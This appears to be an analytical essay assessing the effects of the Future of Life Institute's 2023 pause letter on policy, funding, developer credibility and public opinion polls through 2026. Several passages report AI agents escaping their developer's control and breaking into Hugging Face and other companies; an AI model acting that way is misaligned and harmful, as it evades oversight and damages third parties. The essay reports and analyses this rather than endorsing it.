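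People who wanted less regulation of any kind caused most of the setbacks to laws on present harms. Colorado postponed its law from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have blocked rules on both discrimination and catastrophe. The Senate removed the ban after what WLRN (2025) calls a sweeping backlash from both parties. President Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

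The critics have a better example in Europe. The AI Act's duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, were to follow a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The high-risk rules had been the core of the original draft, while legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission cited the cost to business and unfinished technical standards, and did not say that catastrophe mattered more. Still, protection for job applicants against biased software will come later than the documentation requirements for frontier models.

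### The British case

Britain came closest to doing what the critics feared. In April 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, at first largely to build British capabilities. By the autumn the taskforce was working on extreme risks. The government had left most present harms to existing regulators, but in February 2024 it announced just £10 million to prepare them for AI.

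The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had a similar balance. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unexpected leaps in ability or loss of control, and the fourth covered everything else, including elections, bias and human rights. The organizers said they did not mean to play down wider harms, which they thought other international bodies and national laws handled better. In an open letter, over 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that the people most affected by AI had no place at it. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, said in London on the opening day that a faulty algorithm is existential for an old man who loses his health coverage because of it.

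The organizers had a reasonable case for inviting 28 countries to discuss dangers that cross borders. But a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so each one on loss of control leaves one fewer for discrimination. FLI's claim that the concerns don't exclude each other is true of legislation, since lawmakers can pass laws on both, but not of a summit agenda.

The priority given to catastrophe at Bletchley lasted about a year before later summits moved away from it. At Paris in February 2025, the hosts gave much more time to jobs, culture and energy use, and this time Amodei, of Anthropic, spoke of a missed opportunity.

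On 14 February 2025 Britain gave the AI Safety Institute, set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, a new name, the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would instead study serious security risks, such as the use of AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. This is the clearest case of a government dropping a present harm to focus on larger dangers. But the same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and sexual images of children, which are present harms. The change also came three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. If Britain wanted good relations with Washington, it had a reason to avoid the words "safety" and "bias" that was unrelated to fears of catastrophe.

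### Where the money went

Foundations that funded work on present harms kept funding it after the letter. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, with no timetable. In October 2025 a group that included some of the same foundations announced $500 million over five years.

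Work on catastrophic risk had more money per organization than work on present harms, and got it from different people. Open Philanthropy, its biggest funder, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on it. Most of FLI's money came from a single gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. He gave it two years before the letter, so the letter cannot have diverted it, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have given it to DAIR.

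The claim that warnings of catastrophe drew lawmakers and funders away from present harms is *partly borne out*. It fits Britain from 2023 on, where catastrophic risk took up most of a summit, received most of the new money and eventually became the only concern named in an institute's title. It does not fit the United States, the EU or the large foundations, all of which did more about present harms after March 2023 than before. Even in Britain, the cause was the general alarm of that year, and there is no evidence of how much of that alarm came from FLI's letter.

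### Whether the hype paid

Investment in AI companies did grow, as Bender would have expected. Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the increase, and ChatGPT is a much simpler explanation. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* cites Microsoft's plan to invest $10 billion in OpenAI as an example of hype, but Microsoft announced that plan in January 2023, two months before the letter. Its next example is the $1.3 billion raised for a company co-founded by Reid Hoffman, who thought the letter had hurt its own cause.

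If AI companies gained from warnings of catastrophe, they should have welcomed them, but on the whole they did not. In March 2026, three years after the letter, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House were still attacking FLI for "doomerism", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Swoboda and colleagues add that OpenAI employees complained to regulators in 2024 about agreements that kept them from reporting safety risks. It would be odd for a company that profits from fear to restrict such reports.

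Kapoor and Narayanan predicted more specifically that exaggerated fears would make companies lock their models down further, keeping outside researchers from finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did keep their best models closed, but they had commercial reasons to. Meta gave away Llama 2 within four months of the letter, and by 2026 anyone could download a model a few months behind the frontier.

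Another version of the hype argument concerns the companies' own warnings. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI firms' alarming statements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She has a point about the incentive, because an executive who says that his product could endanger humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily capable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI, so such statements are widely reported. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which studied three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, found more doubt and tension in their reporting than the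 usual complaint about hype suggests.

Two months after Bender's remark, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made it harder to call the companies' claims of power unsubstantiated. The incident also undermined the division between speculative and present harms, because agents that escape their developer's control and attack another firm fit both categories. DAIR's point about responsibility held up better, since the states that opened investigations investigated OpenAI.

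The companies did gain influence. Their chief executives went to the White House in May 2023 and to Bletchley in November, where they agreed with governments on how to test their models. If the main danger is a future system that only a few firms could build, officials will want to talk to those firms, and the workers and artists DAIR wanted heard have less to contribute. Still, Swoboda and colleagues are probably right that executives of rich companies would have had access anyway, as oil and tobacco executives did.

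The claim that hype would help the companies is *not borne out* financially, because they prospered for other reasons. It is *partly borne out* for influence, because the focus on catastrophe gave them a central role at one important summit, though they were already hard to leave out by then.

### Allies against the companies

FLI's later conduct is some evidence of whether it meant what it said about present harms. In October 2023, it joined Encode Justice, a youth movement that had campaigned against biased algorithms, in publishing *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to leaders in Congress. The two groups rejected "the false choice" between today's harms and tomorrow's. They asked for a licensing system in which independent evaluators would test AI for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control, and developers would have to show that an advanced system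 was fair as well as safe before releasing it. Congress did not create such a system.

In March 2026 DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with FLI on harm from chatbots and companion apps. Hardin (2026), in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*, describes two planned products. One is a course to help crisis counselors recognize when a chatbot has contributed to a patient's distress or dependency. The other is an online form where anyone, including parents and teachers, can report harm to the state, which will use the reports to write new laws. FLI called the partnership the first formal one of its kind. Neither product existed when FLI announced the partnership, so the announcement is evidence of where FLI was putting its effort, but not that the work had helped anyone.

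A few days earlier FLI had helped organize *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories object to a "race to replace" people at work, in care and in friendship. According to Dawn, its demands include labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and the consumer group Public Citizen signed, along with the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, also signed. In June 2023 she had called existential risk a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about regulation.

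Whittaker need not have changed her mind about the risk of catastrophe, because the declaration is mostly about the power of AI companies, which she and DAIR have always opposed. Bender's remarks to the BBC two months later show that people were still arguing about whether catastrophe is a real prospect. The two camps disagree about what AI will become, but both want the same firms held to account.

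FLI also had a tactical reason to move in this direction. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people respond to jobs and mental health but not to extinction, a group that fears extinction does better to campaign about chatbots and children. FLI's advertisements in five states that spring used the slogan "Protect What's Human". Critics had worried in 2023 that talk of catastrophe would take attention from present harms, but by 2026 those harms were bringing attention to the people who worried about catastrophe.

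The critics could make the same complaint about a letter that ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group, sent to the Senate on 16 September. FLI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed it alongside Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which have spent decades on ordinary harms to children and consumers. The signatories ask for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits because, they write, advanced AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Chatbot safety for children appears near the end, in a list of other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

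## Whether the letter cost its authors credibility with developers and governments

By 2026 FLI's allies included unions, churches and consumer groups, which can put pressure on politicians but can't stop a training run as developers can. Reid Hoffman thought the pause letter had turned developers against FLI. He told Axios in September 2023 that the letter "hurts the cause" and accused its authors of "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. Hoffman had a stake, since his company, Inflection, was building large models. But some people who shared FLI's fears also thought it had handled the letter badly.

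Hoffman was talking about both FLI's reputation and the prospects of slowing AI down. FLI could have ruined its reputation while others won support for the idea.

### What the organizers wanted

Tegmark told Albergotti that by early 2023 there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" about AI, but that people kept quiet for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". He wanted them to feel safe asking whether to slow down, and he never expected an immediate pause. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, similarly said in the institute's six-month review that he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded.

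Both men were speaking after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to claim a modest aim. Aguirre did something similar that month when he called the coming British summit the best hope of slowing AI, which Axios reporters described as "a subtle reframing" of his original goal. But signatories had given Struckman and Kupiec much the same account in the spring, before the six months were up.

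Annoying developers might have been acceptable if the aim was to start a public argument. It would have been a serious problem for signatories such as Peter Reiner, who thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", because a manager can't cite the letter to justify caution if colleagues think it is a joke.

### Signatures that were not real

FLI let anyone add a name online and at first displayed names without checking them. Journalists with advance copies saw Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list, which made it look as if Altman wanted his own company to stop. When Gorrell asked FLI about the two names for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name came back after the letter's release, and then the rapper Ja Rule appeared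 near the top. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cites *The Guardian*, also lists Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among the fake signatures. LeCun announced that he had not signed the letter and did not agree with it.

FLI stopped displaying new names until it could check them, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. By then several people who worked in AI, and belonged to the community Hoffman had in mind, had told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they didn't trust any of it. One reader in the forum discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* pointed out that LeCun had already heard about his false signature, so most of the damage to FLI's reputation was done.

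The mistake was embarrassing, but it did not change who really supported the letter. Reuters confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari. The mistake was also easy to avoid. Two months later, the organizers of the next major AI statement verified every signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

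### Doubts about motives and arguments

Musk's real signature caused trouble for longer than the fake ones. Spinellis argued in 2023, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, that a limit set at GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while other companies caught up, including many that employed signatories. Then Musk started xAI. Three years later, TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, a report on a different FLI project, still mentioned xAI's founding. Cuthbertson (2026), in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, likewise wrote that some of the 2023 signatories had gone on to found AI companies. Most signatories did not run an AI company, but critics could point to Musk and the others who did.

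The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed and promoted the letter, described pushback from "practically every front imaginable", some of it about Musk's motives. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he called the letter imperfect but thought much of the criticism was mistaken.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, was the sort of insider FLI needed. He asked signatories whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until about a week earlier and, if so, how they could now call it an existential danger. He also asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to the death of his children had "a few too many gaps" for him. Although he disagreed with FLI, he was still willing to listen and invited readers to persuade him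 to sign.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, said that asking for a pause so early was crying wolf and would make future alarms less effective. If AI caused no disaster for several years, people would remember the false alarm just as the real danger arrived.

The letter's wording also had few defenders. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, one of the signatories who replied to Struckman and Kupiec, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another had not read the whole letter. A large majority of the 37 did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. People who agree on very little may sign a vague compromise, but few of them will defend its details against critics.

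The letter's reputation declined among people who shared the signatories' fears, including Mowshowitz. In March 2023 he listed its flaws but wrote "I am happy it exists". In January 2026, in his newsletter thezvi, he called it "a mistake" and added that he had said so at the time.

### What lab chiefs signed and what they didn't

If FLI had lost credibility with developers, they would probably have refused to sign later warnings about AI, stopped answering FLI's questions, or used the letter against it.

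Developers had their first chance to refuse to join another public warning about AI less than ten weeks after the letter's date. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, though none of them had signed FLI's letter. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection and was Hoffman's business partner, also signed while the pause letter was still in the news.

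The lab chiefs had good reason to prefer that sentence, because it required nothing of them. FLI had asked them to stop work on their next products, and they would probably have refused anyone who asked, so we can infer little about FLI's credibility from their refusal in March. But CAIS introduced its statement by saying it could still "be difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks of AI, so FLI had evidently not yet achieved what Tegmark said he wanted.

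| Statement | Organizer | What signatories asked for | Heads of leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4 | None from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | CAIS | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Suleyman |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | None named in FLI's announcement |
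| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that FLI helped coordinate | 34 principles on human control and company liability | Not invited |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of the labs | Government support for tools to slow AI deliberately | Amodei |
| Team Human, 2026 | CAIS, with online video makers | A global slowdown through international agreements | None known |

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* drew far more signatures than the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon after the launch. An undated copy of the statement shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute later displayed 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total. Anyone can sign online, so these totals measure reach and enthusiasm more than expert opinion.

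The list of prominent names is better evidence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak, who had all signed in 2023 and signed again. The new names include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. People with reputations to protect were willing to associate publicly with FLI.

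This time, according to CAIS, Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not specify how a ban would work. In 2023 FLI had specified a length and a limit for the pause, and critics had attacked both. Ball signed the employees' letter in July 2026, by then working at a lab, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He could evidently support a request to slow AI down if it was cautious enough and came from the right people.

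The heads of the leading labs have not returned to FLI in the same way, but FLI has mostly stopped asking them. The 2025 statement would ban what several of the labs say they are trying to build. Cuthbertson reports that the organizers of the 2026 declaration deliberately left out industry figures. The companies do still talk to FLI, which publishes a scorecard of their safety practices. In December 2025, FLI announced that five leading companies had taken part in the scorecard's survey for the first time. A company that thought FLI had no credibility could have ignored the survey, though it may have replied to avoid a low grade.

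### Where the labs got the idea of slowing down

In 2026 the heads of the leading labs began making an argument close to that of the letter they had declined to sign in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Altman replied that his company had been discussing this for weeks, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

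Altman, Amodei and Anthropic did not credit FLI. Altman and Amodei both cited the breach, and Amodei also cited the speed at which AI was improving itself. Anthropic pointed to its own research from the month before when it endorsed the employees' letter. Amodei attributed his silence in 2023 to the limits of models at the time, not to FLI's credibility. He wrote that those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

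The labs had also thought about slowing down before FLI asked them to. In the pause letter, FLI quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that at some point the leading developers might need to limit how fast they increased compute, and added "that point is now". In September 2023, the month of Hoffman's interview, Anthropic promised in its safety rules to stop scaling up its models if its safety procedures could not keep pace. Meta made a similar promise in 2025. Sanders quoted both promises in a 2026 letter accusing the companies of betraying their commitments. Developers were therefore still willing to promise a pause after FLI's letter, although they would judge for themselves whether the conditions for one had been met.

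In July 2026, the lab employees asked Washington for ways to "pace" AI, and their request does not contain the word "pause". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the employees did not want anyone to stop or slow down yet. They may have avoided "pause" because of its association with the 2023 letter, but most of them probably did not want a pause, in which case "pace" was the accurate word.

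FLI may still have helped indirectly. A lab chief who asks for a slowdown in 2026 is repeating an idea that people have discussed for three years, and Axios wrote in September 2023 that the letter had helped make deep fears about AI normal. However, no document or public remark connects the labs' change of mind to the letter, and the break-in at Hugging Face is enough to explain the timing. We can say only that the letter did not stop developers from reaching a similar conclusion when they had their own evidence.

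This also counts against Aschenbrenner's fear. When the alarm came in 2026, the lab chiefs took it seriously despite the earlier one.

### Access to officials

Several people who signed the letter were soon advising governments. Marcus testified to a Senate committee beside Altman in May 2023, and Bengio and Russell testified beside Amodei in July. In October Tegmark took part in one of Senator Chuck Schumer's closed AI forums for senators. Britain invited FLI to the Bletchley Park summit, then chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. These people were prominent before the letter, so the invitations don't prove that it helped them. But officials who thought the letter had discredited its supporters could have invited other experts.

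FLI has kept some of that access. In February 2024 it published an open letter on threats to humanity with The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. In 2026 it began working with Florida's government on harm from chatbots, and that September it co-sponsored a New York forum on autonomous weapons with six governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Neither the work with Florida nor the forum concerned pausing AI. Still, governments that regarded FLI as a fringe group would hardly have worked with it.

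FLI had access to policymakers but did not get the laws it wanted. Aguirre told Axios in 2023 that he was hopeful Congress would legislate in 2024, but it didn't. In his one-year review, he listed Biden's executive order, the Bletchley declaration and the EU's AI Act as progress but called the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned".

### Who the backlash was aimed at

Amodei made the strongest case that alarmism had lost the support of governments. In January 2026 he wrote that at the peak of worry about AI in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He thought they sounded like religion or science fiction and wanted extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was already clear then that a backlash would follow and that the subject would become politically polarized and stuck. By 2025, AI's opportunities were driving many political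 decisions more than its risks were.

Amodei did not name FLI, and he said the less sensible voices had often risen through sensationalist social media accounts. Still, part of his description fits the letter. FLI asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and wanted a halt before anyone could show that the next models were dangerous. But Amodei himself signed a warning of human extinction in 2023, so talk of everyone dying can't be all that separates the less sensible voices from the sensible ones.

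People had started to confuse the letter with more extreme proposals within about a week of its release. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by three researchers at Washington think tanks, said that FLI wanted to freeze AI research and deployment, though FLI had exempted most of both. The paper then turned immediately to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *Time* that governments should be ready to launch "airstrikes" on rogue data centers. Yudkowsky had declined to sign FLI's letter because he thought six months was far too short. Readers who remembered the two proposals together would have thought the letter much more radical than it was.

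Other events gave opponents more reason to be hostile. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, many people in Silicon Valley blamed board members who were close to the AI safety movement. In 2024 investors and several AI companies campaigned against SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed legal duties on AI developers. By then "doomer" had become a common insult for anyone who feared an AI catastrophe, including people who had never heard of FLI.

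Mowshowitz rejected Amodei's explanation and blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also blamed the passage of time, because people took the fact that nobody had died yet as proof that the fears were overblown. Aschenbrenner had predicted something close to this second cause. The Internet Governance Project taunted that humans were still around while attacking a new Anthropic proposal, so it was using the letter against a company whose chief had not signed it.

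The dates fit Mowshowitz's account better than Amodei's. Governments did more about AI risk for over a year after the letter, and the American retreat began after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. The Republican platform had already promised in July to repeal Biden's order on AI, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "radical leftwing ideas". The platform did not mention alarmists. Vice President Vance did attack the safety movement in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Dislike of the movement therefore played some part in the retreat, along with a general opposition to regulation and a desire to beat China.

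### How the White House treated more cautious messengers

How Washington received the lab chiefs is a rough test of whether a milder messenger would have done better than FLI. Amodei had avoided the language he disliked and opposed a halt to training, and the American government used his company's product. If FLI's manner had been the problem, the White House should have been more receptive to him.

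Trump administration officials have called FLI's work doomerism and said it would help China, but they have treated Anthropic, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, in much the same way. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would favor it. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

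Trump's government was partly open to the subject. About two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Vance told the companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence and has shown a draft bill to congressional offices in both parties.

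Other politicians were more receptive in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the pause letter. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of the strongest state AI laws called reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". Five days later the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties. Lawmakers also reacted to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic that month and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Later in September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call but wanted practical solutions.

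Miotti cited FLI as evidence of political support for a ban, but he was referring to its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which had signatories from both parties. The 2023 letter's clearest trace in legislation is still the quotation in Sanders's draft bill on data centers. CAIS has meanwhile moved towards FLI's original position. It avoided any policy demand in 2023, but in 2026 the pledge in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a worldwide slowdown. If the 2023 letter had discredited requests for a slowdown, a group that had been so careful about its wording would probably have asked for something else.

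The claim that FLI lost credibility with developers is *partly borne out*. The false signatures and Musk's rival company gave developers reasons to distrust it, and no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is known to have signed an FLI statement on AI since. The larger claim, that the letter hurt its cause with developers, is *not borne out*. The heads of those three companies warned of the risk of extinction from AI within ten weeks of the letter and backed a slowdown in 2026.

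The claim is *not borne out* for governments. Officials in several countries kept working with FLI and its signatories, and although the White House dismissed them, it was just as dismissive of executives who had never signed. It is *untested* whether a more careful letter, with checked signatures and no fixed number of months, would have persuaded more people.

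## What the public came to think

Aschenbrenner's worry about crying wolf applies to the public at least as much as to developers. If the pause letter had discredited its cause with ordinary people, support for slowing AI should have fallen after March 2023. Pollsters began asking about a pause within days of the letter and have asked about the pace of AI ever since.

### Polls on a six-month pause

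YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of the respondents, 69 per cent supported a pause (41 per cent strongly) and 13 per cent opposed it.

That question presented only one side, backed by 1,000 experts. After some criticism, YouGov ran a second poll a week later and randomly gave each of 1,000 citizens one of three wordings. The simplest didn't mention the letter, another repeated the original question, and the third added critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 adults. Its question mentioned "some" technology leaders on each side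 and offered a neutral answer.

| Poll in April 2023 | What people heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| | The letter, its fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Technology leaders for and against | 51% | 25% |

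The first result was probably too high, but even in the poll least favorable to FLI, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents two to one.

YouGov's second poll found no sign that hearing about the letter reduced support for a pause. Support was 61 per cent among people who were told about the letter and 57 per cent among those who were not. About 330 people answered each wording, so the margin of error on that difference is 7 or 8 points. The increase may be chance, but a drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely. Hearing the critics' reply made no visible difference either. But the poll was taken less than three weeks after the letter, too early for anyone to call the letter a false alarm.

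### The same questions, three years on

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) reports that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2025, up 13 points since 2021. Pew's figure rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023 and has hardly moved since.

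In Gallup's series with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The rise reversed nearly all of the decline that a critic of the letter could have cited in 2025 as evidence of the fatigue Aschenbrenner had predicted. The share changed most among adults under 30, rising from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

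Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a third polling series, in which the share of registered voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years, to 63 per cent in December 2025.

None of these questions is about slowing AI down. The nearest thing to a long record on that is a question about whether AI is moving too fast. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, asked it in 2023 (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). In 2026 several pollsters asked close variants, including Pew (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026), which asked three times between May and July. The latest poll is from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults at the end of September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too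 fast*).

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
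| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The last column makes the polls easier to compare, because some pollsters let people say they were unsure and others seem not to have. In that column, the share rose from 60 per cent in 2023 to between 65 and 75 per cent in 2026. The polls used different wordings and panels, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but nothing in the table suggests a fall.

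Majorities also still favor a pause when asked about one directly. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent favored a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and included no argument against it, so it is comparable to the YouGov questions that were worded more favorably to a pause.

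### Two figures that everyone repeats

After the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He did not name a poll, but the figure is about right. The nearest matches are Pew's 63 and 2 per cent and YouGov's results from May and July.

His other figure, that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if development slows, comes from Gallup. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans and independents.

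Gallup's question is better than most because each answer means giving something up. But Gallup did not ask which rules people meant, and data security is a much more familiar worry than losing control of AI. In the same survey, 79 per cent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most respondents evidently wanted both safety rules and an American lead in AI. The survey dates from 2025 and does not reflect events in 2026.

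### Parties and countries

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on a pause. At the start of June 2026 YouGov (2026) found a small difference on the pace of AI development, with 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans answering "too quickly". By late September AP-NORC put those figures at 76 and 54 per cent. President Trump had spent part of that month calling the warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view. But AP-NORC and YouGov recruit respondents differently, which could account for part of the wider gap.

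Trump's voters have not come to share his position on a pause. In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of six countries to choose between pausing AI, because it is already good enough, and developing it further for its benefits. Irtafax, a Ukrainian news site, reports that 44 per cent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 chose the pause and 40 per cent chose further development.

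About half of people in the six countries wanted a pause, from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The United States, Canada, France and Spain fell in between. In each country, between 30 and 40 per cent wanted to carry on. Rethink Priorities got similar numbers in 2023, which suggests that support for a pause settles around half when people hear a decent case against it.

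Opinion worldwide differs from opinion in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025.

### What people mean by "too fast"

People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, especially if it sounds prudent, and the Sentience Institute measured this tendency. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the institute asked instead about opposing such regulation, 37 per cent said they opposed it. The two figures add up to 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent of people would apparently have agreed with either. Correcting for this probably still leaves a majority for regulation, but the same survey's 69 per cent support for a six-month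 pause should be adjusted down similarly.

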